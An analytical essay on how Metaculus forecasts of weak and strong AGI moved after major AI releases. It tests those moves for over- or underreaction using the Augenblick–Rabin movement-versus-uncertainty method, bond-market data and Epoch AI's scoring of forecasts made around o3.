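The weak AGI question shows why the allowance matters. Its median was 30 October 2027 in December 2022. By late March 2023, after GPT-4, it was somewhere between mid-2025 and January 2026, and in November 2024 it was 2 October 2027. The date had moved 21 to 27 months later in the 20 months since March 2023. The formula allows for all 20 of those months, so by that measure forecasters had undone only 5% to 25% of the jump, although a chart would show all of it gone. If their probability was spread evenly over time, the allowance is ten months, and they had undone 50% to 60%. Either way, they expected weak AGI sooner than they would have if they had learned nothing since December 2022.

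The table applies the formula to the large moves with usable later values. "Kept" means forecasters had undone less than a quarter of the move, and "undone" means they had undone at least three-quarters. "Extended" means the date had moved further in the same direction. The actual number of months elapsed is in brackets.

| Move | Size | After about 3 months | After about 6 months | After about 12 months |
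|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, weak | 18 years earlier | Kept (3) | Kept, 19% undone (6) | Undone, 77% (14) |
| Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, weak | 11 years earlier | Extended (2) | Extended (6) | Extended (11) |
| Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, strong | 12 years earlier | No value | Extended (6) | Extended (11) |
| Gato, weak | 3 years earlier | No value | Extended (6) | Extended (9) |
| Winter of 2024–25, weak | 7 months earlier | No value | No value | Kept (10) |
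| Winter of 2024–25, strong | 40 months earlier | No value | Undone, 75% (8) | Partly undone, 60% (12) |
| Lengthening of 2025, strong | 43 months later | No value | Undone (5 to 9) | Undone (10) |

The GPT-3 row deserves little weight because its starting value comes from about 20 people. The 2022 jumps clearly lasted, but new models kept being released. If forecasters overreacted to PaLM in April and would have corrected themselves by July, the release of Gato in between could have hidden the correction. The label "Extended" therefore doesn't show that the original jump was the right size.

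The best-documented jump that faded is the one on the strong question in the winter of 2024–25, after the announcement of o3. How much of it faded depends on the starting date, taken here as the August 2033 median that Andrews and Farboodi give for the end of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Wiblin's figure. It also depends on the week. On 29 January 2026 the median was November 2033, which means 80% of the jump had been undone. Four weeks later the median was April 2033, according to a copy of the page stored by Longterm Wiki, which puts the share undone at 60%. With the larger allowance from the February 2025 curve, that 60% drops to about 40%.

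The lengthening that followed did not last either. The strong AGI page on Metaculus has since shown a median of 15 April 2030, which is nearly seven months earlier than the 8 November 2030 on the list from the second half of 2026 and eleven days later than the low of February 2025. The page lists an article published on 10 November 2026, so this median dates from after the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

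Between those two months, the date moved more than three and a half years later and then all the way back, so comparing the two months alone shows no change. The expected wait fell from just over five years to less than three and a half, although the passage of time alone would have pushed the date into 2032 or beyond. It is too early to say whether the latest move will last.

The bond market provides the only record of reactions to an average release over a fixed follow-up period. Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields stayed lower for about six weeks after the typical release. So the reaction didn't vanish within days, but six weeks is short compared with the eight months or more that the strong AGI forecast took to move back in 2025.

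### When a forecast should have no direction

A good forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as strong AGI by April 2030, should not move in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky assumed this when he mocked the response to Gato. The forecaster can expect to change the probability, perhaps by a lot, but the possible rises and falls must cancel out when each is weighted by its likelihood.

A median date does not have to balance in this way. Imagine that AGI can arrive only in 2030, 2035 or 2060, and that a test result tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad news:

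| | 2030 | 2035 | 2060 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 25% | 35% | 2035 |
| After good news | 60% | 25% | 15% | 2030 |
| After bad news | 20% | 25% | 55% | 2060 |

Every probability in the top row is the average of the two below it, so the forecaster is being consistent. But the median will move either five years earlier or 25 years later, which averages to ten years later. A predictable drift in a published AGI date therefore doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad.

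The balance also includes the possibility that AGI arrives tomorrow. AGI has not arrived on any day on record so far, and each day it doesn't, a forecaster who learns nothing else should lower their estimate of the chance that it arrives by any given deadline.

A crowd's forecast can drift after a release even if each forecaster is rational. If half of the forecasters update in the first week and the others over the next two months, the aggregate keeps moving in the direction of the original news. It can also overshoot and then reverse if newcomers or the newest forecasts dominate it for a week.

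### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test from the principle that forecasts shouldn't move in a predictable direction. It can detect forecasters who change their minds too much or too little, even if no one knows what the right forecast was.

The test compares two quantities for a yes-or-no event with probability p:

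- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The reduction is its starting value minus its final value.

For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. The reason takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

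A rational forecaster at p expects q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

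A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and again to 70% makes three changes that each contribute 0.04, so the movement is 0.12. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The movement is three times what that reduction would justify on average.

This doesn't show much, because a rational forecaster can receive good news, bad news and good news again. Someone who starts at 50% and follows a question until it resolves will average a total movement of 0.25, and some paths will have several times that. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a movement above 2.07 on a single path from 50% is enough to reject rational updating with 95% confidence, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points. Across many questions, differences due to luck cancel out, so a much smaller average excess is evidence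 against rational updating.

#### Testing an AGI forecast

Augenblick and Rabin also show that the test fails if a forecaster reports only an expected value. A series that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 is very unusual for a probability but ordinary for the expected value of something that might turn out to be −1,000 or 1,000. Without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, nobody can say which moves were too large. The same problem affects a median AGI date, so the swing from 2030 to 2033 and back cannot show that forecasters were irrational.

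The chance of strong AGI by early April 2030 is a probability, so the test applies to it. If the probability is spread evenly between each quartile and the median, the chance was 50% in February 2025, 33% at the end of October, 44% in the second half of 2026 and 50% in November 2026. The movement is about 0.045, and the uncertainty has not fallen.

This path has the pattern of overreaction, but the amount is less than a fifth of the movement a rational forecaster starting at 50% would average before the question resolved. The calculation also uses only four values, so it misses any swings between them. Metaculus's data files would allow a better calculation, but the AGI questions would still give only a few paths, all driven by the same news.

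#### Tests on larger sets

Tests on large collections of forecasts give mixed results. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty, so these forecasters changed their minds somewhat too much on average. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. In sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, the two measures were nearly equal once the economists had removed the rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

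A forum user ran the same test on Metaculus's community predictions for 5,335 questions, using the second half of each question's life. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about a quarter across all topics and by about half on the 199 questions about AI. Neither excess was statistically significant, and the set included numeric questions, for which the test has no proper scale. The excess is in the same direction as in the geopolitical data, but it is weak evidence that Metaculus overreacts to AI news.

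### Years of shortening

The longer history suggests that forecasters react too little to each piece of news rather than too much. Forecasters who do this have to keep moving in the same direction as the evidence builds up. For example, someone who goes from 50% to 60%, 70% and then 80% has a movement of 0.03 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.09.

*Big Ideas 2024* (2024), a report from ARK Invest, a US firm that invests heavily in new technology, turned this idea into a forecast. One slide plots the expected number of years until strong AGI, based on Metaculus data up to 3 January 2024. The number fell from 80 before GPT-3 to 50 when OpenAI announced it, 34 at the time of an advanced Google chatbot, 18 at the launch of ChatGPT and eight at the launch of GPT-4. Two lines extend the plot towards 2030, one labelled "If forecast is well-tuned" and a much steeper one labelled "If forecast error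 continues".

The forecast wait has not kept falling as fast as the steeper line implied. The fall from 80 years to eight took about three years if it ended with GPT-4, and about three and a half if it ended in January 2024. At that pace, the wait would have been between two and four years by the end of 2024, but Andrews and Farboodi report a median more than eight and a half years away at that point. By November 2026, the wait would have been at most 16 months at the same pace, but it was 41 months.

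The other line was too cautious. It put AGI at the start of 2032, eight years after January 2024, and the median is now nearly two years earlier. Its label is also slightly wrong, because forecasters who have the right date in mind and receive no news will move it later as time passes without AGI. They need some good news every year to keep the date fixed.

ARK's choice of points makes the decline look smoother than it was. The strong question opened only in August 2020, so the values of 80 and 50 must come from the weak question. ARK notes that it derived some estimates from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. The five labelled points also skip 2021, when the weak question's median date moved 15 years later in little more than a year.

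Still, the fall is hard to attribute entirely to luck. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a median wait of 80 years in May 2020 implies about a 10% chance of AGI by January 2032. By January 2024, the forecast put that chance at 50%. If forecasters are rational, a probability that starts at 10% should reach 50% at some point no more than one time in five, because otherwise 10% was too low. This limit covers the whole path, so it holds even if we choose the most dramatic endpoint. But the argument is weaker because people examine the AGI questions for having moved so much, and among hundreds of long-range questions, some will make a one-in-five climb by chance.

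Bond investors may have had a similar run of surprises. Björkegren points out that the estimates for 2023 and 2024 add up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term Treasury yields, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Such accumulating falls suggest that AI kept surprising investors in the same direction, because investors who had noticed the pattern should have traded on it before the next release and so ended it. When Björkegren included open models, the cumulative effect was close to zero, so the pattern may come from the choice of releases.

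*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If Metaculus forecasters do the same, their forecasts should move too far after a routine release and then partly reverse, but move too little after a breakthrough.

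Two of the jumps fit the pattern. In April 2022, forecasters' probability of weak AGI by October 2042 rose about 22 percentage points, and they later raised it further. In the winter of 2024–25, their probability of strong AGI by August 2033 rose about ten points, but they later reversed much of that increase. Two cases are far too few to confirm the pattern, and it isn't obvious that the reasoning models of that winter were weaker evidence than PaLM.

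### Whether a lasting jump was right

A jump can last because forecasters were right or because they kept believing the same mistaken argument. Only outcomes can show which, and so far the forecast dates that have arrived have passed without AGI. After GPT-4, the median forecast for weak AGI was between mid-2025 and January 2026. The question was still open on Metaculus's list from the second half of 2026, after both dates had passed. The February 2025 forecast for strong AGI gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 10 October 2026, which has also passed.

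The forecast from before GPT-4 scores better than the later one on whether weak AGI would arrive by January 2026, because it gave that less than a 50% chance. But until AGI arrives, the more sceptical forecast will score better on every question of this kind. This would be true even on the day before AGI arrived, and even if the sceptical forecast had put AGI a century away.

Resolved questions offer a fairer test. Metaculus scored its own AI forecasts in 2023, partly in response to criticism that they were close to chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. A perfectly calibrated crowd, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, would do worse on those questions, scoring above 0.207, nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore too uncertain to show whether the forecasts were well or badly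 calibrated.

The 88 questions about dates and quantities are closer in form to the AGI questions. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a date forecast into many yes-or-no forecasts (by 2027? by 2028?) and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, clearly better than the 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. But an even spread is a weak baseline, since almost anyone can rule out parts of the range.

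Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across its AI questions would not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The questions cover company strategy, laws and funding as well as what AI can do. The record also includes almost no long-range questions. In March 2023 the site had only eight yes-or-no questions, on any subject, for which it could score forecasts made five years before the question resolved.

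In an earlier count, Metaculus forecasts leaned toward expecting too much AI progress. Across 41 questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve Yes, and 11 did. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time if the questions were independent, but they were not, because one slow year for AI can affect many of them at once. Most ran for less than a year, and some resolved No only because nobody had tried the task or submitted the result to a journal. Forecasters before the language-model boom may therefore have expected too much of the coming months while, judging by what followed, putting AGI much too far away.

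The forum user who measured movement on Metaculus also found that, across 33 resolved AI questions, forecasts that moved more than the fall in uncertainty warranted tended to have worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.36). This is probably because hard questions produce both large swings and bad scores, though needless updating may instead make forecasts worse.

#### Forecasts made as o3 arrived

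Epoch AI scored a survey directly relevant to the jump of winter 2024–25. Around the time o3 was announced, 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If o3 had made such people overexcited, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

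| Test | What it measures | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems (1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
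| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too high on one test, close on two and too low on two. On FrontierMath, where o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, the median forecast was almost exactly right. The same forecasters made the low revenue estimates that Wiblin cited. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Outside the tests, they clearly overestimated only public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

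These results make it hard to argue that in 2025 forecasters moved the AGI date later because AI had fallen short of the expectations o3 had raised. But they don't show that April 2030 was a better median than November 2033. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 made bolder predictions about the tests, though they were about as accurate as the others. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

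People can also agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland's median forecast was about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how strongly they treat good test scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. Neither had much reason to change his forecast after a year in which scores came out roughly as expected.
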